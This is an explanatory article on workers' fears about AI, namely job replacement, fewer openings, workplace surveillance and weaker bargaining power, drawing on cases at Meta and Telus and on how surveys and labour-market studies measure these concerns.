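# Workers' concerns about AI: job replacement, narrowed opportunities, surveillance and bargaining power

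## The four concerns and how they can be checked

Workers' concerns about artificial intelligence (AI) are the ways they expect their employers' use of it to leave them worse off. The best known is losing a job to a machine. Surveys and unions also record three others: that people will have fewer jobs and promotions to move into, that employers will use AI to watch their staff, and that workers will have less power to negotiate over pay and conditions. Much of the recent research takes November 2022 as its starting point, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and gave the public easy access to generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content on request.

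People who argue about these concerns often have different ones in mind. We can't use a count of layoffs to tell whether call-monitoring software is making staff ill, or a survey of workers' fears to tell whether any of them has lost a job.

### Four concerns in one company

All four concerns arose at Meta in the spring of 2026. On April 23 the company told staff that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled, according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). The same week, it was installing software on US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots to train AI, according to Roytburg's *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026). Andrew Bosworth, the head of technology, told employees that they could not opt out.

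Replacement means that a worker loses a job because AI now does the work. This is narrower than losing a job because of AI, as Meta's 8,000 job cuts show. Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, attributed the cuts to efficiency and the need to "offset the other investments we're making", which Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) identified as heavy spending on AI. By that account, people lost their jobs to help offset spending on AI, whether or not AI could do their work. But an employer's stated reason is weak evidence, and "efficiency" could easily cover some work that software had taken over.

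Narrowed opportunities are fewer openings, promotions or career paths, even where the employer dismisses nobody. The 6,000 unfilled roles that Meta withdrew are an example. Nobody lost a job when they were withdrawn, but the people who would have been hired won't know that they missed out.

Surveillance covers two overlapping practices. Electronic monitoring is the automatic collection of data on what workers do, say or where they are. Algorithmic management is software that partly or fully does a manager's work of instructing, monitoring or evaluating staff. Meta's monitoring programme was unusual because its declared purpose was to teach AI models how people use things like dropdown menus, not to grade employees. Staff still objected, worrying that the software would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to build systems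 that could replace them, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

Bargaining power is the ability to win better terms. It depends on what each side can fall back on without an agreement, so an employer who can turn to AI may have less need to agree. Meta's tracking programme illustrates how hard bargaining power is to observe. After more than 1,500 employees signed a petition, Meta let staff pause the software for up to 30 minutes at a time, as The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* describes. Meta suspended the programme on June 22, but only after an engineer found that the collected data, including private conversations, was accessible across the company. In September the programme was still suspended, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if it came back. It is unclear how much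 of this resulted from the petition and how much from the data exposure.

The concerns can contribute to one another. The Irish Times' *Meta employees who sought leave were tagged by AI for mass lay-offs* (2026) reports that a lawsuit filed in California alleges Meta used AI tools and monitoring data to identify whom to lay off, and that the tools tagged employees who had sought leave. If the allegation is true, surveillance helped decide who lost a job, though it didn't cause the layoffs.

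But each concern can also arise without the others. Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) reported that Meta moved another 7,000 people into AI groups that May, and that Gale wrote that the new structure would be "flatter" and have "smaller teams". Those people kept a job at Meta, but a flatter company has fewer layers of management, so some of them may have lost the promotion they were working towards. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reported that some reassigned staff complained to US media of "mind-numbing" tasks designed to train machines, which is a different kind of loss. In Britain, Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) reported that Co-op Legal Services has AI score its staff's customer calls against more than 50 criteria. An employee who dislikes that would still dislike it if the firm guaranteed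 every job for life. A worker can also lose bargaining power without a layoff, if the boss refuses a raise because software could now do the work, even if the firm never buys the software.

### Tasks and jobs

Automating a task is not the same as eliminating a job. Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and in *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) thought AI tools would rarely be able to do nearly all of an occupation's work. That judgement was about the tools of early 2023 and is now dated. The distinction between tasks and jobs still holds, because the effect of automating one task depends on the job's remaining tasks and on how much work there is to do.

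An invented call centre has 100 agents and receives 10,000 calls a week, 4,000 simple ones that last four minutes each and 6,000 hard ones that last twelve. The company installs a chatbot that handles every simple call, which automates 40% of the calls but only 18% of the agents' time (16,000 of 88,000 minutes). It could then dismiss 18 agents, which would be replacement. It could instead wait for 18 to leave and hire nobody, which would narrow the opportunities of people who would have applied. Or the cheaper service might attract customers. If the number of hard calls rose by 22%, all 100 agents would be busy again, but their jobs would be worse because every call would be hard.

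In an interview about call centres published by the DeGroote School of Business at McMaster University in Canada, the interviewee describes that last effect, with AI handling the simple calls and leaving agents with the complicated ones that make customers angry.

Call-centre agents at Telus, a Canadian telecommunications company, report having to use an AI "co-pilot" that suggests responses, sales offers and troubleshooting steps during calls, and they give feedback when it makes mistakes. Some fear that they are training their replacement, while Telus says that the tools support staff. Share Lawyers' *AI Anxiety Grows in Canada's Telecom Industry as Workers Fear Job Losses*, a law firm's summary of a CBC News report, includes both positions. The tool's current use is consistent with either, so deciding between them would require data on how many agents Telus employs a few years later relative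 to the number of calls.

### What would count as evidence

If AI is replacing workers, the separation rate, which is the rate at which people leave or lose their jobs, should rise. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) measures separations using the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey of households. Interviewers question the same people for four months in a row, stop for eight months, then question them for another four. Researchers can therefore count how many people who had a job one month were unemployed or out of the labour force the next.

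Separations are an imperfect measure of job replacement, for several reasons that Canadian telecom unions described to members of parliament in April 2026, as recorded in the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026). Nathalie Blais of the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) said that employers get around the legal protections on technological change by offering voluntary departures instead of layoffs. A statistic that counts only layoffs would miss these departures. When a member asked whether companies were already laying people off solely because of AI, Roch Leblanc of the union Unifor replied that companies introduce it so gradually that the link is hard to establish. Separations can also result from offshoring. Corey Mandryk of the United Steelworkers described technicians on the Rogers mobile network, by then employed by the contractor Ericsson, who had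 to train colleagues in India to take over their work. For the technicians, this looks much like replacement by software, including having to train a successor, but the work went to other people. The unions are an interested party, but the measurement problem does not depend on their account.

Researchers can check for narrowed opportunities in data on hiring and job postings, but neither source is complete. A posting doesn't show that anyone was hired, and many promotions are never posted, so a career that stalls inside a company shows up only in records that follow the same person for years.

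Checking the concern about surveillance requires evidence of how many employers use surveillance tools and how those tools affect workers. Leblanc told the committee that AI examines every word of the calls his members handle, and called surveillance the main AI-related challenge for telecom workers. His testimony covers one industry. Surveys of employers can cover more, but their results depend on what the researchers count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a broad definition in its brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* The definition includes software that only allocates work schedules, and the tools need not contain any AI. A high figure under such a definition does not measure AI surveillance, and even a precise figure would not show whether the tools raise stress or speed up the work.

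Bargaining power can't be measured directly, so the closest proxy is the pay and conditions workers end up with. *3,000 United Steelworkers members reach new contract with TELUS* (St. Pierre, 2026) reports that about 3,000 Telus workers ratified a contract in the autumn of 2026. It included wage increases totalling 12.25% over four years and nine months (roughly 2.5% a year), better job protections when the company redeploys work, and new limits on GPS tracking. These terms alone don't show whether AI has weakened the union, because nobody knows what it would have won from Telus without AI. Checking that requires a comparison, for instance with similar workers whose employers don't have AI tools.

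CUPE's (2026) brief to the Canadian Senate makes similar distinctions, with separate headings for job loss, for monitoring, and for consultation and negotiation.

### Exposure scores

Studies that compare occupations need a number for how much AI could affect each one. Many take it from Eloundou and colleagues, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI. They started from O\*NET, a database that breaks 1,016 US occupations down into 19,265 tasks, and asked whether a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering its quality. Human raters and the model GPT-4 each sorted the work into three classes:

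- E0: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1: the model alone, used through something like ChatGPT, can halve the time.
- E2: the model alone cannot, but software built on top of it could.

The score that later studies mostly use, called β, is the share of an occupation's tasks in E1 plus half the share in E2:

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

An occupation with ten equally important tasks, two of them in E1 and four in E2, scores 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. E2 tasks get half weight to account for the extra investment needed to build the software. This weight is a convention, and it strongly affects the results. By the human ratings, 21.6% of occupations have at least half of their tasks exposed under β, but the figure is 2.3% if E2 tasks count for nothing and 47.3% if they count in full.

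Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their score. It does not separate AI that helps a worker from AI that displaces one, so β can be the same for an accountant who gets twice as much done and for one whose firm now needs half as many accountants. The raters knew language models well but knew less about most of the occupations. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on only about two thirds of the labels under the β weighting, and barbers came out as fairly exposed. The labels also describe the models of early 2023, and occupations that scored low then may be highly exposed to the models of 2026.

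### Difference-in-differences

A score of this kind estimates what AI could do. To find out what AI has done, researchers mostly use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a more affected group with the change in a less affected one.

Suppose employers post 2,000 vacancies a month in highly exposed occupations before ChatGPT's release and 1,600 afterwards, a fall of 20%. In barely exposed occupations, postings fall from 1,000 to 900, or 10%. Attributing the whole 20% to AI would overstate its effect, because something else, perhaps a weak economy, also cut postings where AI could do little. Subtracting the second fall from the first leaves 10 percentage points as the estimated effect of AI.

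The subtraction is accurate only if postings in both groups would have fallen by the same 10% without AI, an assumption known as parallel trends. Suppose high interest rates had hit software companies hardest, so that postings in the exposed group would have dropped by 18% anyway. The true effect of AI would be 2 points, but the method would still give 10. Researchers check whether the two groups moved together before the date in question. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but this doesn't prove that the groups would have kept moving together without AI.

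Hartley and colleagues use a version without a sharp line between two groups. Each occupation gets a "dose" equal to its exposure, and they estimate

$y_{ot} = a_o + d_t + \theta\,(D_o \times Post_t) + e_{ot}$

Here $y_{ot}$ is the outcome, such as the logarithm of job postings, for occupation $o$ in month $t$. The term $a_o$ absorbs lasting differences between occupations, and $d_t$ absorbs changes common to all of them in a given month. $D_o$ is the exposure score, $Post_t$ is 1 from December 2022 onwards and 0 before, and $e_{ot}$ is the unexplained remainder. The aim is to estimate $\theta$, the extra change in the outcome associated with one more unit of exposure. The assumption is also more demanding, since occupations at every level of exposure must have followed the same trend.

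Such studies can miss losses that all occupations share. If AI cut postings by 5% in every occupation, $d_t$ would absorb the loss and $\theta$ would be zero. An out-of-date exposure score also pushes $\theta$ toward zero, because some of the supposedly unaffected occupations are then affected too. The estimates can also be imprecise. If the estimate in the invented example were a fall of 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 22 to a rise of 2, the result would be "not statistically significant" because the interval includes zero. But it would be just as compatible with a fall of 20 points as with no change. A study that finds no significant effect rules out only effects outside its interval.

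### Who answers a survey

The evidence that workers hold these concerns comes from surveys, and its reliability depends heavily on how respondents were selected. In a probability sample, researchers draw respondents at random from a known population, so they can generalise to that population with a stated margin of error (about 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 people). An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered, or whom the researchers reached through a mailing list, a panel or a union.

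The gap between the two can be large. In a union where 30% of members worry about AI, a questionnaire emailed to every member might draw replies from 8% of the worried members and 3% of the rest. Worried members would then send 53% of the replies. A bigger mailing list would not help, because the error comes from who replies. Probability samples have the same problem when many of the people drawn refuse to take part, but the researchers at least know how many refused.

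Many surveys fall somewhere in between. Hartley and colleagues describe theirs as a simple random draw from Dynata, a company that supplies survey respondents, and they weight the answers to match the US workforce on traits such as age, education and race. The draw represents Dynata's pool, but whether it also represents workers depends on how people got into that pool. Weighting by age or education won't correct for other differences between the pool and the workforce, such as how comfortable people are with new technology.

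## How many workers are worried, and what the survey questions measure

Published figures for the share of people who fear that AI will cost jobs run from about 10% to just over 70%. Most of the spread comes from the questions. Pollsters ask some people about their own job and others about the whole country, and worrying about a loss isn't the same as expecting it. There are four questions to keep apart, each with a recent American figure:

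- Am I worried about my job? Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported for the polling company Gallup that 27% of US workers worried in August 2026 that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.
- Do I expect to lose it? In another Gallup survey, from February 2026, 18% of employees thought AI or automation was very or somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years, according to Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.
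- Will my industry shrink? In December 2025, 60% of workers expected AI-related layoffs or a smaller workforce in their industry, as Bracha, Hagler and Tang (2026), in *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, found for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston.
- Will the country have fewer jobs? In June 2026, 71% of US adults thought that AI would lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

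A worker can consistently answer no to the first two and yes to the other two.

### Worry and expectation

Gallup has asked workers since 2017 whether they worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete. The share who did stayed between 13% and 17% until 2021, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*. It then rose from 15% in 2021 to 22% in August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Worry about layoffs, pay, hours, benefits and offshoring didn't rise significantly over those two years, so the increase wasn't part of a general rise in job worries. The share was 20% in 2025 and later rose to 27%.

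The size of the latest rise is uncertain. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults, according to Sputnik's *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), but the 27% covers only those with jobs. If about 700 of them were working, and the 2025 survey included the same number of workers, the seven-point rise has a margin of error of four to five points either way, and weighting would widen it. Worry very probably increased, but the increase could have been anywhere from about 3 to 11 points.

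It is also unclear what these workers were worried about. Gallup asked about technology in general, though the timing of the increases points to AI. In the same poll, 24% worried about a layoff, slightly fewer than the 27% who worried about obsolescence. If everyone had taken "obsolete" to mean losing their job soon, all of the 27% should have worried about a layoff too. Some of them were probably thinking of something slower, such as their skills losing value.

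In February, Gallup asked the more definite question of how likely it was that new technology, automation, robots or AI would eliminate the respondent's current job within five years. It drew 23,717 employed adults at random from its probability-based panel, for a margin of error of 0.9 points (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026, *‘I don’t need help’*), so the increase from 15% in 2025 to 18% is unlikely to be chance. The 18% combines workers who answered "very likely" with those who answered "somewhat likely". *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis) reports that only 3% to 4% of workers chose "very likely" in most of Gallup's surveys since 2023. Most of the combined total therefore chose "somewhat likely", which could mean a 20% chance to one person and a 60% chance to another. Hartley and colleagues asked for a percentage instead and got an average of 20%. This isn't comparable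 with Gallup's 18%, because it is an average chance and Gallup's figure is a share of workers.

More people can reasonably worry about a loss than expect it, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Answers also depend on the time horizon. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed working-age adults in Britain, the US, Denmark and India, and 37% of those in work thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace them in the next ten years. More people should agree with a prediction that has twice as long to come true, although the different set of countries may also have raised the figure.

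The Boston Fed study has the lowest figure for worry. Bracha and colleagues asked a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 household heads to rate, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much), a statement about being worried that they would lose their job to AI. Just over 10% of workers chose 4 or 5 in December 2025, up from 5% a year earlier.

A moderately worried worker who picks 3 isn't counted, which may explain much of the gap with Gallup's 27%. The statement is also narrower, because it is about AI and job loss, while Gallup asks about technology and obsolescence. The survey covers only household heads, so it leaves out most young adults who live with their parents, and younger workers tend to worry more. Bracha and colleagues also tried a broader definition on the same respondents in the same month. It added workers who feared lower wages, and those who were considering other work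 and didn't think they could adapt to AI, and this change alone raised the share from 10% to 18%.

### Why workers fear for their industry but not for themselves

Among workers in trade, manufacturing and transportation, Bracha and colleagues found that 3% were worried about losing their own job to AI, while 65% expected AI-related layoffs or fewer workers in their industry. At least 62% therefore expected losses in their industry but were not counted as worried about their own job. Each figure could be off by several points in a survey of this size, but sampling error can't explain a gap this large.

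The two answers can be consistent. If all 1,000 workers in an industry correctly expect AI to eliminate 50 of their jobs, all of them should answer that the industry will shrink. But their average chance of losing their own job is only 5%, and few people would rate their worry about that at 4 out of 5. The industry question counts a loss of any size, so we can't tell from the 65% whether these workers expected their industry to lose 5% of its jobs or 50%.

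Some workers may also expect AI to narrow opportunities, mostly for other people, rather than replace current workers. A warehouse worker who thinks employers will stop filling the jobs of people who leave would answer yes to the industry question but have no reason to fear for their own job.

Or workers may expect the losses to fall on somebody else in the same industry. A truck driver might think AI will replace the company's dispatchers and accounts clerks but not its drivers. Some people are probably also too optimistic about themselves. If everyone in an office expects half the staff to lose their jobs, but each person expects to stay, some of them are wrong.

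To measure how much of the gap is due to optimism, researchers would have to ask workers what share of their industry's jobs will be lost to layoffs and how likely they are to lose their own. If workers expected the industry to lay off 20% of its staff but put their own chance at 5% on average, their answers would be inconsistent. The published figures don't include either number. But optimism alone is a poor explanation, because workers in consumer services also expected losses in their industry, and 23% of them were worried about their own job. Optimism would have to be far stronger among drivers and factory workers than among these workers, so I would put more weight on the kind of work drivers and factory workers do.

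Workers can expect AI to both eliminate and create jobs. In firm services, 15% of workers feared for their own job, and 54% expected AI to create new positions.

The same split between personal and general fears appears in national polls. O'Brien and Sanders describe a Fox News poll from March 2026 in which about six in ten registered voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates over the next five years. But about seven in ten employed voters were "not very" or "not at all" concerned about their current job.

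In 2026, 71% of adults surveyed by Pew Research Center expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs, and 10% thought AI would not make much difference. The 71% is the highest of the main American figures and the least direct measure of workers' worry about their own jobs. The 3,488 respondents came from Pew's standing survey panel and included students and retired people. Many of today's workers will also have retired within 20 years, so they can expect fewer jobs without fearing for their own.

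### British polls and their sponsors

Two British unions' polls produced much higher figures for people's own jobs. In August 2025 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 47 unions, published a poll in which half of the public were concerned about AI's impact on their job. The research firm Survation carried out the poll in July. According to HRreview's *Majority fear AI will threaten jobs, TUC poll finds*, the exact figure was 51%, and it covered anyone concerned that new technologies, including AI, might put their job at risk or worsen its terms.

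Because of that "or", the 51% includes people who expect to keep their jobs on worse pay. A similar widening of the definition raised the Boston Fed figure from 10% to 18%. Some of the coverage dropped the distinction. The Independent's headline, *Nearly two-thirds of young adults fear AI will take their jobs*, presents a concern about jobs or conditions as a fear of replacement. The article also describes the 51% as a share of working adults, while Personnel Today describes a poll of 2,600 UK adults.

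The TUC had an interest in the result, though that is a smaller problem than the breadth of the question. It released the poll with its *Building a Pro-Worker AI Innovation Strategy* (2025), which calls for more collective bargaining and for workers' representatives on company boards. But it hired an outside polling firm to survey the general public, and concern was almost the same among Labour (52%), Conservative (49%) and Reform (52%) voters, so the result doesn't depend on the left-leaning voters who might be friendliest to unions.

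The sample is the bigger problem in the survey by the GMB, a general union. In GMB's *Half workers worried AI will take their job* (2026), 48% of more than 5,000 workers were worried that AI would take their jobs, and 58% thought it would take away jobs in their workplace. The question about workers' own jobs is much narrower than the TUC's, so 48% is startlingly high next to the 10% in the Boston Fed data. The GMB announced the results on June 8, during its annual congress, with a call for legislation to protect jobs. If it reached these workers through branches or mailing lists, worried workers are probably overrepresented, despite the sample's size.

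The small gap between the GMB's two figures is some evidence that people who felt personally threatened were more likely to answer. The GMB poll's figures for workers' own jobs and for their workplace differ by 10 percentage points, while the Boston Fed survey's figures for fear for one's own job and expected losses in the industry differ by 50. The difference in questions would also explain this partly, because a workplace is closer to a worker's own job than an industry is, which would shrink the gap in any sample.

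In the GMB poll, 29% of workers said their employer had already introduced AI, and 26% of those workers, or under 8% of everyone polled, said it was doing tasks they would usually do. Most of the worried workers were therefore worried about something that, as far as they knew, AI was not yet doing in their own job.

Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes in Britain, announced that 26% of employees were worried about AI leading to job losses (Acas, 2025). It had commissioned the polling firm YouGov to survey 1,023 employees online between March 27 and April 1, 2025. YouGov asked for each employee's single "biggest concern" about AI at their workplace, so the 26% leaves out anyone who worried about job losses but worried more about something else, such as errors (17%) or the lack of regulation (15%). Since 75% named some concern, the share with at least some worry about job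 losses could be anywhere from 26% to about 75%. Those who chose job losses may not have been worried about losing their own job.

The largest of these surveys is the least informative about AI. ADP, which sells payroll and personnel software, surveyed more than 39,000 workers in 36 countries in late summer 2025. In *Workers around the world are scared*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that only 22% strongly agreed that their job was safe from elimination, and attributes workers' fear to AI. But the statement, as Lichtenberg gives it, doesn't mention AI, and a worker who fears a recession or a takeover would give the same answer. The other 78% also include people who agreed, but not strongly, so not all of them are afraid.

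This cut-off also makes it hard to compare countries. The share who strongly agreed was 5% in Japan, 28% in the US and 38% in Nigeria. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in insecurity, and some may reflect how readily people in each country choose the most extreme answer on a scale. ADP also has a commercial interest, since it sells to the managers it advises to reassure and retrain anxious staff. We could learn little about AI from the 22% even if the sponsor were disinterested.

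### Who worries more

Younger workers worry more about their own jobs. Sputnik reports that in Gallup's August 2026 poll, 34% of workers aged 18 to 44 worried about their jobs becoming obsolete, compared with 19% of those aged 45 and over. That gap is too large to be sampling error. Gallup also found a gap in 2023, when the figures were 28% for ages 18 to 34, 23% for ages 35 to 54 and 13% for older workers, according to *Replaced by a Machine?* from America's New Majority Project. In the TUC's poll, concern reached 62% among people aged 25 to 34.

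Some age gaps in polls of the general public exist partly because older people are more likely to be retired and have no job to lose. About one in three British adults think AI could put their job at risk, and nearly half of those under 50 do, according to Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*. Retired people lower the first figure more than the second. Gallup's age gap is between workers, so retirement doesn't affect it.

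On the question about the whole country, the ages differ much less. Pew Research Center found these shares expecting AI to lead to fewer US jobs:

| Age | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

Adults under 30 were less pessimistic than middle-aged people in 2024 but about as pessimistic by 2026. People aged 50 to 64 are about as likely as adults under 30 to expect fewer jobs, but in Gallup's data older workers are much less worried about their own jobs, probably because many expect to retire before AI affects them.

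Younger workers are also more hopeful. Lichtenberg reports that in the ADP survey, 20% of workers aged 18 to 26 strongly agreed that AI would have a positive impact on their job in the next year, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Young workers could be both more hopeful and more worried if they expect AI to change their careers more, for better or worse.

Education used to protect people from this worry, and it no longer does. The figures for 2021 and 2023 come from Gallup, and the 2026 split by education from Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian report on the latest poll:

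| Workers who worry that technology will make their job obsolete | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| College graduates | 8% | 20% | 29% |
| No college degree | about 24% | 24% | 25% |

Graduates account for nearly all of the increase since 2021. The share of them who are worried rose from 8% to 29%, a change far outside the margin of error, but the four-point gap between graduates and other workers in 2026 is too small to show that graduates now worry more. The rise is also consistent with what language models do, which includes the kind of writing and analysis that many graduates do for a living.

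Bracha and colleagues found a similar change among the most educated respondents. In 2024, none of those with a doctorate or professional degree were worried about losing their job to AI, but a year later 14% of doctorate holders and 11% of professional degree holders were. A panel of 1,300 probably contains only a few dozen people with doctorates, so the 14% may be fewer than ten people. The increase is consistent with Gallup's data, but the exact figure is unreliable.

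The evidence on income is from 2023, when 27% of workers earning less than $100,000 worried about obsolescence, compared with 17% of those earning more, according to America's New Majority Project. The pattern by seniority is similar. In the ADP survey, 18% of staff without management duties strongly agreed that their job was safe, compared with 35% of top executives. Executives may feel safe for reasons unrelated to AI, so this is weak support for the income pattern. Since 2023, graduates' worry has kept rising while other workers' has not, so the income gap may have narrowed.

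Jacobs found in June and July 2026 that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. This reverses the pattern of earlier automation, which mostly threatened routine manual work, and matches the exposure scores, which are highest in office jobs.

The survey may misstate the size of this gap. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, an AI developer that supported the survey. The polling organisation More in Common filled quotas for age, sex, education and region instead of choosing people at random. The biggest difficulty is with the Indian respondents, whom it reached online. Of those in work, 84% had white-collar jobs, compared with 65% to 71% in the other three countries, and Indians were unusually concerned about automation. Some of the apparent difference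 between occupations could therefore be a difference between countries.

The larger share of Indians among the white-collar workers can't explain most of the gap, however. Based on the sample's proportions, Indians made up about 29% of the white-collar workers and 15% of the manual and service workers. If occupation made no difference and Indians were 30 percentage points more likely than everyone else to expect replacement, this imbalance would produce a gap of about 4 points between the two groups. Jacobs found a gap of nearly 12 points.

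The Boston Fed data seem to show the opposite, but they group workers by industry, while Jacobs grouped them by occupation. Fear for one's own job was most common in consumer services (23%) and leisure services (21%). These industries employ many people in manual and service jobs, but also white-collar workers, such as a hotel chain's bookkeepers. The surveys also asked different questions, and a waiter may be worried about AI now without expecting it to replace waiters within ten years. A breakdown by occupation within each industry would show which workers account for the high figures.

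## Why people who use AI more fear it more

Workers who use AI at work are more likely than other workers to expect to lose their jobs to it. The most detailed evidence comes from Hartley and colleagues, who surveyed 25,146 Americans in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. About 7,500 of them used generative AI at work. The researchers asked for the "probability (0-100%) that you will lose your job due to generative AI" over the next two years. The average answer was 25% among users, 18% among non-users and 20% among all workers.

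The question behind these averages was missing from the first wave of the survey, went only to people who used AI at work in the next four, and went to everyone only in March 2026. The figures for non-users and for all workers therefore come from a single wave, and we can't tell whether workers as a whole became more afraid over the period. The survey also ended early for anyone who had never heard of generative AI, so the non-users are people who knew about it.

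The averages are high partly because a minority gave high estimates. Among non-users, 53% put their risk below 5%, compared with 40% of users. If the people in both groups who answered below 5% averaged 2%, the other non-users must have averaged about 36% and the other users about 40%. The seven-point gap therefore comes mostly from the larger share of non-users who feel safe, and less from differences in fear among everyone else.

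Hartley and colleagues compare the 20% with a 2024 New York Fed survey, in which workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason at 13% over one year. At a constant risk, that would be about 24% over two years, so AI would have to account for most of the job losses workers expect. A real increase in fear since 2024 could explain some of this. But naming one cause in a question also draws attention to it, and some people answer 50% when they mean they don't know. The difference between users and non-users is more informative than the 20%, because both groups answered the same question.

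### Hours and tasks

Among AI users in the same broad occupational group, those who use AI ten more hours a week state a risk 3.2 percentage points higher, after adjusting for gender, race, age and education. The median user spends five hours a week with AI and, by this estimate, would state a risk only 1.6 points higher than someone who hardly uses it. Hours of use therefore explain little of the seven-point gap between users and non-users, unless the first few hours matter far more than later ones.

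Hartley and colleagues also split users at the median stated risk and compared what the two halves used AI for:

| Task | High-fear users | Low-fear users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers conclude that workers learn from experience how replaceable they are. Someone who uses AI to draft emails sees it speed up their work, while a programmer who uses it to write code sees it do the central part of the job.

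The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it doesn't compare people in the same occupation. Lawyers and marketing agents are both among the occupations that use AI most for writing, and writing is central to both jobs. But among those who used AI, lawyers put their risk at 10.9% and marketing agents put theirs at 38.4%. The survey reached only 14 marketing agents, so their figure is very rough. Still, the difference is easier to explain by the protection a law licence gives than by what either group has seen AI do.

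Occupation could also explain some of the link between hours of AI use and perceived risk, because the occupational groups are broad. Software developers and database administrators are in the same group, yet the developers who used AI estimated their risk at 26.4% on average and the administrators at 12.3%. If developers also use AI for more hours, and fear for their jobs because the market for programmers is weak, hours and perceived risk would be linked even if nobody had learned anything from using AI.

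Careless answers are another possible cause. People who click through the survey at random will state an average risk of about 50%. They will also tick rare tasks, such as equipment maintenance, more often than real users do, and tick writing less often. A modest number of such people would fall mostly in the high-fear half and produce a pattern like the one in the table. However, Hartley and colleagues included attention checks, one of which told respondents to pick purple as the colour of grass.

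### The Gallup panel and the polls that disagree

Carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appears in Gallup's probability-based panel. *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026) analyses four waves of the panel from 2023 to early 2026. In most waves, people who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to think it "very likely" that technology would eliminate their job within five years. Few workers chose that answer, so the gap was several percentage points, with a maximum of 6.7 in 2024. The paper estimates that frequent users perceive about 3 to 12.9 points more risk, depending on what the model adjusts for.

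Changes in the gap over time are hard to interpret because the makeup of the frequent-user group changed as it grew. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) reports that the group rose from under 10% of employees to over 27%. Frequent users in 2026 are much more typical of workers overall than the early adopters who made up the group in 2023.

Some polls seem to show the opposite. Anthropic (2026), which develops the AI model Claude, commissioned a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans for its *Public Record*. Of those who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss from AI, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. But the survey presented job loss as one of 20 possible harms from AI, and didn't ask respondents how likely they were to lose their own jobs. Its result is compatible with the others if AI users worry more than non-users about their own jobs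 but less about other people's.

A survey of about 9,700 Claude users is harder to reconcile with the pattern. Anthropic (2026), in its June *Economic Index* report, found that the users who most often handed whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job security. The respondents were customers who chose to take part, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs. People who were already enthusiastic about AI may also delegate more to it. Anthropic couldn't rule out this explanation, although the result barely changed when it adjusted for how long people had used Claude.

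By contrast, Anthropic's earlier study of Claude users, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), found that perceived job threat rose with the speedup people described. The exception was people whom AI had slowed down, such as artists and writers, who also felt threatened. Anthropic did not ask respondents directly about speed or job threat, but used Claude to infer both from open-ended answers.

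### Does using AI create the fear?

Hartley and colleagues' study also found no statistically significant effect of AI on job postings or separations, so mass layoffs in exposed occupations are a poor explanation for users' fear. Alarming forecasts don't explain it well either. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which participants read versions of an expert forecast that machines would replace workers in many professions. Only the version that set the date at 2060 significantly raised their worry about job loss. Users' personal experience may therefore play a part in their fear.

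But workers who use AI report gaining tasks as well as losing them. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that, among 26,104 European workers who used a computer at work, AI users were 12.9 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to report losing tasks. They were also 10.1 points more likely to report new ones.

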